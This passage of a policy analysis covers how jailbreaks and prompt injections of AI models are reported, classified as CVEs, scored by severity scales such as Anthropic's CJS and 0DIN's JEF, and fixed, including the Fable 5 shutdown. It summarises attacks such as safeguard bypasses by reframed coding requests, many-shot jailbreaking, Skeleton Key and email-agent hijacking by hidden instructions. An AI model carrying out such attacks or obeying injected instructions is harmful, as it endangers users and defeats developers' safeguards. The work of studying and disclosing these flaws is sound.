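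OpenAI's two bounty teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher doesn't have to guess the right label. The safety bounty pays for ways to evade account bans and controls on automated use, but not for ways to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI can make case-by-case exceptions for flaws with "direct paths to user harm" and clear steps for repair. Such an exception seems unlikely to cover a weapons jailbreak, because the people harmed would probably not be OpenAI's users.

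OpenAI's requirement that a hijacking attack work at least half the time also excludes too much. If an instruction planted on a web page works on only 5% of the agents that read it, the attacker still hijacks about 50 of every 1,000. OpenAI could run more trials of such an attack instead of requiring a 50% success rate.

Other companies have also changed their policies on AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found seven that did so in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. They also compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents and found that most of the incidents involved harmful content, while the policies focused on technical flaws. The incidents come from a database of reports submitted by journalists, users and researchers, which probably overstates the share of content problems because ordinary users can easily notice them. Still, the comparison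 suggests that companies' vulnerability policies leave out much of what goes wrong in public.

### What gets a CVE

The CVE Program has discussed AI flaws for some time without settling whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities. In January 2025 its AI working group was drafting a document on the subject (CVE Board minutes, 2025). By October the group had a draft playbook, and it told the board that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025).

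The rules in force since 25 August 2026 don't mention jailbreaks, but several provisions bear on them:

- Behavior with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. This rules out the rude answer.
- Getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count either, unless the detection is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in how somebody built it. This is the best argument against giving jailbreaks CVEs. It leaves an opening for a coding mistake that makes a classifier skip some messages, and perhaps for a safeguard that nearly every attempt defeats.
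- Nobody may refuse a CVE solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud.
- If a careful effort leaves the matter unclear, the organization issuing the numbers should lean toward assigning one, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

A supporter of the label could fairly argue that the last provision covers a universal jailbreak for weapons questions. An opponent would reply that the provision on imperfect detection already makes clear that such a jailbreak is not a vulnerability.

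Prompt injections are more easily classed as vulnerabilities than jailbreaks are. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists a prompt injection in the software platform GitLab that let an attacker take the contents of a private issue. GitLab's customers could look up the affected versions and install a fixed one. Keller contrasts this kind of case with seven flaws in ChatGPT that might have leaked personal data. He says such flaws typically get no CVE identifier because they concern the system's behavior rather than a patchable defect.

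A simpler reason may be OpenAI's policy of generally not reserving CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers. That policy seems at odds with the rule about cloud products, and the CVE Program has a tag for flaws in services that exist only online. OpenAI could answer that a CVE mainly helps people who have to install an update, which ChatGPT's users don't. But under its policy, whether a leaked file gets a CVE depends on who runs the software as well as on what the attacker did.

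The clearest disagreement is over whether revealing a system prompt counts as a vulnerability. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck issued a CVE, rated medium, for OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant would disclose its hidden instructions to a logged-in user. Microsoft wouldn't call the same behavior a vulnerability in its own services.

The OpsTree entry is in the category *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which covers prompt injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of software weaknesses. According to the catalog, jailbreaking may belong in a different category. In November, one public database listed only 29 CVEs in the prompt injection category, although some prompt injections are probably listed in others.

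Developers have a good deal of influence over whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. If a developer decides that a flaw in its own product is one, other organizations that issue CVEs should generally accept that. A developer that issues its own CVE numbers, as OpenAI does, also gets the first chance to assign one. If it refuses a number for a flaw that is already public, or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organization must make its own decision. If the developer says that an unpublished flaw is not a vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute process. A researcher who wants a quick second opinion on a potent jailbreak therefore has a reason to publish it first.

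## Scoring the severity of a jailbreak after the Fable 5 shutdown

Somebody has to decide how dangerous a jailbreak is and how fast to act. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. They had no common severity scale, and Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for more than two weeks. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have since proposed scales.

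### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

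Amazon, a Glasswing partner that has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had its researchers test Fable 5 that week. They found a way to prompt it that got past the safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

The government learned of the finding on Thursday 11 June, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios reported that at least five more companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

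On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before Anthropic exported either model or gave any foreign person access to it, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Under US export rules, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

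Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday. The government let Mythos 5 return to a set of US organizations on 26 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models four days later, citing a new evaluation of what he called their "diversion risks". Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce".

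### The government's and Amazon's accounts

Officials complained about Anthropic's attitude as much as about the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source believed there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, also said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware reports that he denied any link between the order and the company's earlier clashes with the government, including a bitter dispute over military use of its models.

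The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the company had a real chance to respond. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter didn't explain the specific concern either. Both sides wanted to look reasonable, and no public record seems to settle the disagreement.

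In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, as the place where such assessments happen. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require them to.

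Outsiders can't check the evaluation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter, which left little time to assess the jailbreak. Kessler's answer may still describe the model accurately. According to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

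One official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. In April the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. That was a much broader failure than the one Amazon reported, but the US government didn't explicitly limit a leading model's release until the June order. Officials seem to have been judging what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed completely, while Anthropic was judging what this jailbreak had got it to do.

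Fortune (2026) repeats a more alarming claim from the news site Semafor, whose unnamed sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If that is true, officials had good reason to hurry, but the group may still have gained nothing useful.

Amazon has said little. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, so the tests may not have been Amazon's own idea. It is unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, which is some reason to think its concern was sincere.

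### What the bypass gave an attacker

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, for an outside opinion. She designed Microsoft's first program for coordinating how several companies handle flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an article in *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes.

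By Moussouris's account, Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request about security but helped when they asked for ordinary programming work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because defenders need this kind of help. In her own post, she called for the controls to be lifted.

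Seventy-six security leaders had signed an open letter asking for the same thing when the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, wrote about it. SANS thought the controls probably hurt defenders more than attackers. Sophisticated attackers had already combined several weaker models into capable systems, while many defenders depended on a single supervised one.

Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable 5 had added nothing. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models Anthropic tried on the single exploit reproduced it, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and gives no success rates, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

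Anthropic adds that the bypass reached only its "safety margin". It sets the classifiers to block many requests that it believes are harmless, so a jailbreak can get past them without reaching anything harmful. Fable 5 had a wider margin than any earlier Claude model, so a jailbreak had further to go before it became dangerous.

This argument is good for the vulnerabilities Fable 5 found but weaker for the exploit. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities its classifiers should stop, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The other models could also write this particular exploit, which shows that it did little harm, but the same prompting might still have worked on a harder flaw. The Amazon report couldn't show whether it would have, because much of the test code contained flaws that were already public. Officials were entitled to ask about this,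 but their demand for an answer within 90 minutes is harder to defend.

Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the reply may be too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other techniques with the same aim.

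The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more. If it stopped one more request in every 200, a team sending 1,000 requests a day would face five extra interruptions. After the models returned, Moussouris criticized "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities, so the user may still get the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request too. The classifier therefore seems unlikely to have made anyone much safer.

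According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the Commerce Department had treated as inadequate. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in the random and expert tests for its leaderboard, but this is less useful for judging the old safeguards. The leaderboard came out four weeks after the model's return, so FAR.AI probably tested the strengthened version.

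### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), along with a HackerOne program for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are helping to develop the scale. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level above zero to be several times more serious than the one below.

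A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
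| Ease of weaponization | How much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The first axis, capability gain, is easy to confuse with the third, ease of weaponization. The first concerns skill at hacking, while the third concerns skill at using language models. A technique would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization if it took an expert prompter a week to operate but then produced attacks no human hacker could write.

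Capability gain also depends on the quality of the model's output. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws in a program and only two are real. Anthropic would lower the score because only an expert could pick out the real ones, so a novice would still lack the judgment the model was supposed to provide.

The reviewer scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the reviewer adds the four scores to get a provisional level.

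The reviewer may then raise that level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- One output is serious enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in software that everyone uses. The technique might be narrow or unreliable, but the flaw still needs a quick response.
- The developer has no way to block the technique soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another known one.

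According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic gives its highest severity rating, CJS-4, to a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks, and its lowest, CJS-0, to a harmless SQL injection example from common tutorials.

Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how quickly it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those criminals are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It hasn't given deadlines for the lower levels.

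The Amazon bypass would probably score CJS-0. According to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could do everything the bypass unlocked, so the capability gain was zero and the other axes wouldn't matter. Anthropic made this argument to officials on 12 June and has since made it a rule in its scale. The rule may still be a good one, and Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, is among the companies helping to draft the scale. But a CJS-0 score would not be independent support for Anthropic's side of the dispute.

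### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the zero-gain rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by a huge number of Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own commands on other people's servers.

Suppose a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before anyone else knew about the flaw, and no other tool or model could have found it. The jailbreak would score high on capability gain because it would give the attacker a way into servers all over the world. The reviewer would then score the other three axes. Even if the technique worked only on this vulnerability and scored zero for breadth, the reviewer could raise the final level because the output is so dangerous.

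Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak today and the model produces the same output. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, and anyone can read about it. The attacker gains nothing, so the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it works on the first try and the prompt is widely shared online.

The model behaved the same way both times, and only the other tools changed. A CJS level is therefore hard to use unless the reviewer also states the date and the tools used for comparison. By contrast, the US National Vulnerability Database bases a CVSS score on a flaw's innate characteristics, which don't change when somebody releases a better scanner.

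Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its classifier rules. It treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models could also find it, and as high-risk if they couldn't. A request can move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model, without any change to Fable 5.

### 0DIN's formula and the Frontier Model Forum's proposal

Mozilla's marketplace for jailbreaks has its own scale, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), which helps it decide whether a submission is eligible and rank one technique against another. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula for a score from 0 to 10:

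JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the technique works on, and BM is the share of tested models it works on. RT is the share of subjects, such as different kinds of forbidden request, that a tester can adapt the technique to. FD, or fidelity, reflects how dangerous the replies are.

In a worked example from 0DIN, a technique affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, and works on two of three subjects with an average fidelity of 80%. The terms inside the brackets are 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, so the score is 6.95. Companies count for more than models because a technique that works across several companies has got past safeguards that different people built.

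Another technique might work on only one of those ten models, the most capable in the world, but unlock every subject with perfect fidelity. It would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65, lower than the example above. The formula doesn't account for how capable the model is or whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Under JEF, the two Log4Shell jailbreaks would score the same if the technique had the same reach and fidelity both times.

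JEF scores count how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. CJS scores don't, because Anthropic's breadth axis counts tasks and targets. A researcher who wants to know how many developers to warn would therefore learn more from the JEF score. JEF is also easier to check because 0DIN offers free software and a public calculator, whereas much of a CJS score depends on a reviewer's judgment.

So a marketplace that ranks techniques can reasonably use JEF, but a government deciding whether to withdraw a model shouldn't rely on it. Capability gain matters most for that decision, so CJS is right to start with it.

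In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 10 November 2026). It grades a jailbreak on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. If the Forum's members adopt one scale, researchers won't have to learn a different one for each company, though developers will still have written it.

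### Developers as their own judges

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave object to how much control developers have over severity ratings. FAR.AI tests models for many developers, and Gleave has numerous personal contacts at others. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write, developers contest the severity of findings, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

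A published scale should help a little, because a developer that disagrees with a researcher would have to name the axis in dispute. But the draft doesn't provide for an outside scorer or an appeal. The rule against lowering a score offers limited protection because it applies only after the reviewer has filled in the four axes. A developer that wants a low result can score capability gain low from the start, and it chooses the tools for the comparison.

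The discoverability axis gives a secret technique a lower score, which fairly reflects the danger because fewer people can use it. But a researcher who keeps her technique confidential may therefore get a lower severity level and a slower response than one who publishes it, unless the developer also commits to deadlines for the lower levels.

CAISI, a government tester, could give a second opinion by scoring a bypass itself and publishing the severity level without the technique. Anthropic has already promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and participation in a planned federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. A second opinion would have been useful in June, when neither side had reason to accept the other's judgment. But the government isn't neutral either. Kessler told Congress that companies now know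 his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the president's voluntary process for sharing models before release.

### What reviewers might disagree about

No one seems to have published a test in which several people independently score the same jailbreaks on the CJS scale. Their scores might vary, as scores for ordinary software bugs have. Three experienced organizations gave the 2023 curl bug CVSS scores ranging from 8.1 to 9.8.

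CJS may produce larger disagreements because a zero for capability gain makes the whole score CJS-0, so the difference between zero and one matters far more than a one-point difference elsewhere on the scale. Two reviewers might give the same high scores for breadth, ease and discoverability but disagree on capability gain. One thinks an existing scanner could do the same job and gives it a zero, while the other thinks the model is slightly better than the scanner and gives it a one. The first reviewer reports CJS-0, while the second adds up all four axes and may reach a much higher level.

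Before anyone relies on the scores, the drafters could find out how common this is by giving 20 past jailbreaks to reviewers from several companies, a government institute and a few universities, and comparing the results. If the reviewers often disagreed about whether capability gain was zero or one, the rule would need clearer examples or a less abrupt effect.

Resilient Cyber welcomes the draft as a sign that AI companies have reached a conclusion that people who manage software vulnerabilities reached years ago. But a high CVSS score can mislead, because the flaw may be in a program that hardly anybody uses. CJS is meant to reflect real risk more closely by accounting for what attackers already have and whether they can find the technique. As a result, its scores depend on more judgments and go out of date sooner. Developers could make the scores more useful by always publishing all four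 axis scores with the level, so that readers could see where two reviewers disagreed.

### A baseline that keeps moving

The zero-gain rule has another weakness that would appear only over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that judging each model against whatever else is available can lead to "risk creep", a gradual rise in danger that no single assessment catches.

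For example, suppose that each new model, once jailbroken, finds 10% more vulnerabilities than the best model already available. Each time, reviewers decide that the gain is negligible and score the jailbreak CJS-0. After eight releases, a jailbroken model finds more than twice as many vulnerabilities as the best model available at the start (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14).

The alternative is a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in January 2026. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such a baseline is consistent and clear but could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. It would also make the Log4Shell problem worse each year, because reviewers would give high scores to abilities that everyone already had. The Forum left the choice open in 2025. Reviewers could score a jailbreak against both baselines, using the moving one to decide how urgently to respond and the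 fixed one to track how much danger has built up.

The draft is also not entirely clear about which tools belong in the comparison. FAR.AI found that an attacker could get a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for an estimated $58. If a cheaply jailbroken model counts as an existing tool, then one developer's poor safeguards lower the severity scores of jailbreaks in everyone else's models. Those lower scores may accurately reflect what criminals can do, but they reward the whole industry for the poor safeguards of its weakest developer.

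### Harms other than hacking

CJS covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It assigns no level to a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons, although such a jailbreak could do more harm than most of those it rates. Drafters could adapt the four axes, but they would need a different comparison for capability gain. A reviewer can run a scanner to see whether it finds Log4Shell. To judge weapons advice, a reviewer would have to estimate how much more it helps someone than a textbook or an internet search would, and testing that directly could be dangerous.

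Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, argues that CVSS still suits many security findings in AI products, such as a leak of customer data, but not findings about safety.

Neither scale would help the researcher who found dangerous dieting advice in 30 of 400 conversations, and nor would a version of CJS that covered more subjects. Her case has no attacker, so there is no gain in capability to score. The person at risk is the user, and the severity depends on how often the model gives the advice, how many people with eating disorders ask for it and how likely they are to follow it.

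## Whether telling developers first gets jailbreaks fixed

A private report protects the public only if the developer uses the time before publication to repair the flaw. Makers of ordinary software often do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's effect on vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each one. For the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team was faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. These figures exclude reports that vendors never acted on, but they suggest that a vendor that intends to fix a flaw can usually do so in about four months.

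Nobody seems to have published a similar record for jailbreaks. The evidence consists of individual cases, a few counts of how many developers replied, and surveys of whether researchers notified developers.

### Early cases

In July 2023 Milad Nasr and his colleagues found that an odd, repetitive prompt made ChatGPT recite text from its training data, including a real email address and phone number. The prompt leaked private data rather than eliciting harmful help, but it got past training meant to prevent such leaks. The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, after a standard 90-day window (Nasr et al., *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, 2023).

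OpenAI added a filter for that kind of prompt and changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. According to Feffer and colleagues, it did both only after the paper came out. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024), security researchers at Dropbox, write in one place that the filter followed publication and in another that it was in place by then. OpenAI may have spent the 90 days preparing the filter, but if Feffer and colleagues are right, users got no visible protection until the attack was public. Researchers also have to break the new terms to check the filter.

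In January 2024 the Dropbox team found that a slightly different version of the prompt still got past the filter and worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January the filter blocked the new version as well. OpenAI had asked Dropbox to wait 90 days before publishing but let it publish after 55.

This is the clearest example of a private report leading to a quick repair, though the conditions were unusually good. Dropbox was a business customer, and OpenAI already had an email address for disclosures and a filter it could widen.

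Two companies disclosed jailbreaks that their own staff had found. In April 2024 Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, which exploits the very long prompts that newer models accept. It briefed other developers before publishing. Retraining the model to refuse only delayed the jailbreak, because a longer prompt still worked. Checking and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, cutting the jailbreak's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

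In June 2024 Microsoft described Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that had worked on models from several companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft told the other developers before publishing and added filters for the models it hosts on Azure, its cloud service. Neither case is a good test of what happens to an outsider's report, because Anthropic and Microsoft could start fixing their own products without persuading anyone.

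Outside researchers had mixed results in this period. Feffer and colleagues describe developers' public responses to jailbreak papers up to January 2024 as muted. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about weaknesses in their models, but most of the weaknesses persisted.

### What counts as a fix

Nasr and colleagues distinguish an exploit, which is a particular attack, from the vulnerability it uses. Blocking their repetitive prompt stopped the exploit. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorized a lot of its training data and could be made to reproduce it, which is much harder to fix.

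A developer who receives a jailbreak report can respond in several ways:

- **A new filter.** The developer trains a safety classifier on the reported prompt and similar ones, or writes a rule that blocks them. This can take days and doesn't require any change to the model. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Fable 5 shutdown is a repair of this kind.
- **Retraining.** The developer teaches the model itself to refuse. This could deal with more of the underlying weakness, but Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, note that it can be prohibitively expensive.
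- **Account monitoring.** The developer looks for people who use the technique and closes their accounts. The technique keeps working until somebody notices, and it works again for anyone who opens a new account.
- **Retirement.** The developer withdraws the model, which removes the flaw from service but doesn't stop anyone from trying the same technique on its successor.

The homework helper's developer could quickly build a filter that blocks the pupil's exact rewording, but the pupil could then change a few words. Suppose a tester has 20 versions of the trick, 16 of which work, and reports one of the working ones. After the repair, that one fails, but 12 of the others still work. The developer can truthfully say it has blocked the reported prompt, but a pupil who picks one of the 20 versions at random still has a 60% chance of success, down from 80%.

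A jailbreak prompt is easier to block than the weakness behind it, which helps explain why companies disagree about whether jailbreaks are fixable at all. Piao and colleagues found that OpenAI excluded some AI flaws from its policy because they "cannot be fixed directly", yet OpenAI blocked Dropbox's prompt within five days.

Some weaknesses remain after years of publicity. *ADVERSA* (2026), a March paper that tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, found that several well-known ways of framing a forbidden request still worked. Developers didn't need a private report to learn about these, so a lack of notice can't be the only reason jailbreaks persist.

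### Cases since 2025

In June 2025 researchers told 28 language model providers about Whisper Leak, a way to infer what a user is discussing with a chatbot from encrypted network traffic. They published in November. *Whisper Leak* (2025) names four companies that had fixed the problem by then: OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined, and several never answered despite repeated attempts to contact them.

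A second team found that hidden instructions in a message could hijack AI agents that read and send email. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reports that 22 of the 67 vendors the team contacted acknowledged the problem. All four makers of the underlying agent software did so, but only 18 of 63 makers of finished apps. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, but the flaws were still unrepaired when the paper came out. The team withheld the CVE numbers so that attackers couldn't use them to find vulnerable products.

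Both flaws fit the usual idea of a security vulnerability better than a jailbreak does, so jailbreak reports should, if anything, fare worse.

The best-documented recent jailbreak report comes from Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University, who describes in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded when he reported one technique to them. OpenAI replied within days to a report sent through its content form, asked for details and passed them to the responsible teams. He received no meaningful feedback from Anthropic's safety address in April or May, so he wrote to individual researchers whose addresses he found on the company's papers. One answered and promised to circulate the report. Google never replied to the two reports he made through Gemini's feedback tool.

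Rivasseau waited until September to post the paper, more than 100 days after his last reports. He doesn't say whether any company fixed the flaw. The technique worked best on Claude Sonnet 4, which was already due for retirement.

| Case | Notice | Publication | Response | Did it work afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT training data | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | New filter and new terms of use | Yes, in a different version |
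| Dropbox's version of the same attack | 24 January 2024 | 19 March 2024 | Wider filter by 29 January | The reported version didn't |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Before publication, date not public | April 2024 | Anthropic changed its own systems | Much less often in one test |
| Skeleton Key | Before publication, date not public | June 2024 | Microsoft added filters on Azure | Unclear for other companies |
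| Whisper Leak | June 2025 | November 2025 | Four of 28 providers named as fixing it | No retest reported |
| Email agents | Before publication, date not given | 2025 | 22 of 67 vendors acknowledged it | Yes |
| Universal jailbreak of an xAI model | October 2025 | August 2026, without the method | Automatic reply only | Not stated |
| Rivasseau's jailbreak | April and May 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI engaged, one Anthropic researcher replied, Google didn't | Not stated |

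The last column is the weakest part of the record, because researchers who have published have little reason to test again, and doing so may break the developer's terms. The table also leaves out jailbreaks that developers fixed after a report but nobody wrote about, so it may make telling developers first look less effective than it is.

### How often researchers give notice

Many researchers never tell the developer. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing models, and none reported that its authors had told the affected company first. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 computer security papers, or 22%, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. At that rate, about 18 of the 80 papers would have mentioned disclosure.

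The comparison is rough because many of the 80 papers attacked old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so there was often nobody to warn. But papers that attacked OpenAI's models didn't mention notifying the company either.

*Recognition Without Mitigation*, a survey by Happe and Cito, gives a better comparison because it covers both kinds of flaw. It reviews 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that carry out penetration tests. Nine of them got around a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's developer. Only one of the 54 found an ordinary software vulnerability, and its authors reported it to the vendor. Some of the nine teams may have told the developer without writing about it. Still, researchers in this field seem to see a safeguard as an obstacle to the experiment rather than something a company might want to repair.

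Conferences are starting to ask more of authors. Happe and Cito list six security conferences that can reject a 2026 paper over its ethics, and four of them call for coordinated disclosure when it is relevant. An author who doesn't consider a jailbreak a vulnerability may conclude that the disclosure requirement doesn't apply.

Two papers from 2026 explain why they gave developers no notice. *ADVERSA* argues that its techniques were already public, and withholds the exact prompts. *REPRO*, which presents a program that writes jailbreaks automatically, makes a similar argument and adds that its harmful requests came from public benchmarks that developers already test against. This second reason is weak, because a developer who knows the request still doesn't know which prompt got it answered. *REPRO* also comes with code that lets readers generate their own attacks, which strengthens the case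 for notice. The researchers plan to warn vendors in future if they find attack structures that nobody has reported.

### Why reports go unanswered

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued in the online magazine *AI Frontiers* in August 2026 that disclosure of jailbreaks is broken. They think developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so they blame the reporting system more than the technology. They complain that many developers offer no official way to report jailbreaks, that most existing routes require indefinite confidentiality, and that developers grade the reports themselves.

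They found these routes:

- For jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the only routes are OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties, with their non-disclosure agreements.
- For hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, anyone can use Anthropic's HackerOne program without signing one. It pays nothing, but researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies.
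- Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products and a form for legal complaints. Neither has a place to describe the method, and neither guarantees a response.
- SpaceXAI has a safety email address, the one from which Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programs to outside pressure. The company opened the hacking program just after the Fable 5 shutdown. Their explanation is plausible, since a weapons jailbreak is at least as dangerous as a hacking one. But the danger of weapons jailbreaks is also a reason to control their details more tightly.

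Rivasseau's experience supports most of this account, particularly on Google, but suggests that one claim is a little too strong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. OpenAI did engage with Rivasseau through an ordinary form, though he couldn't have known that it would.

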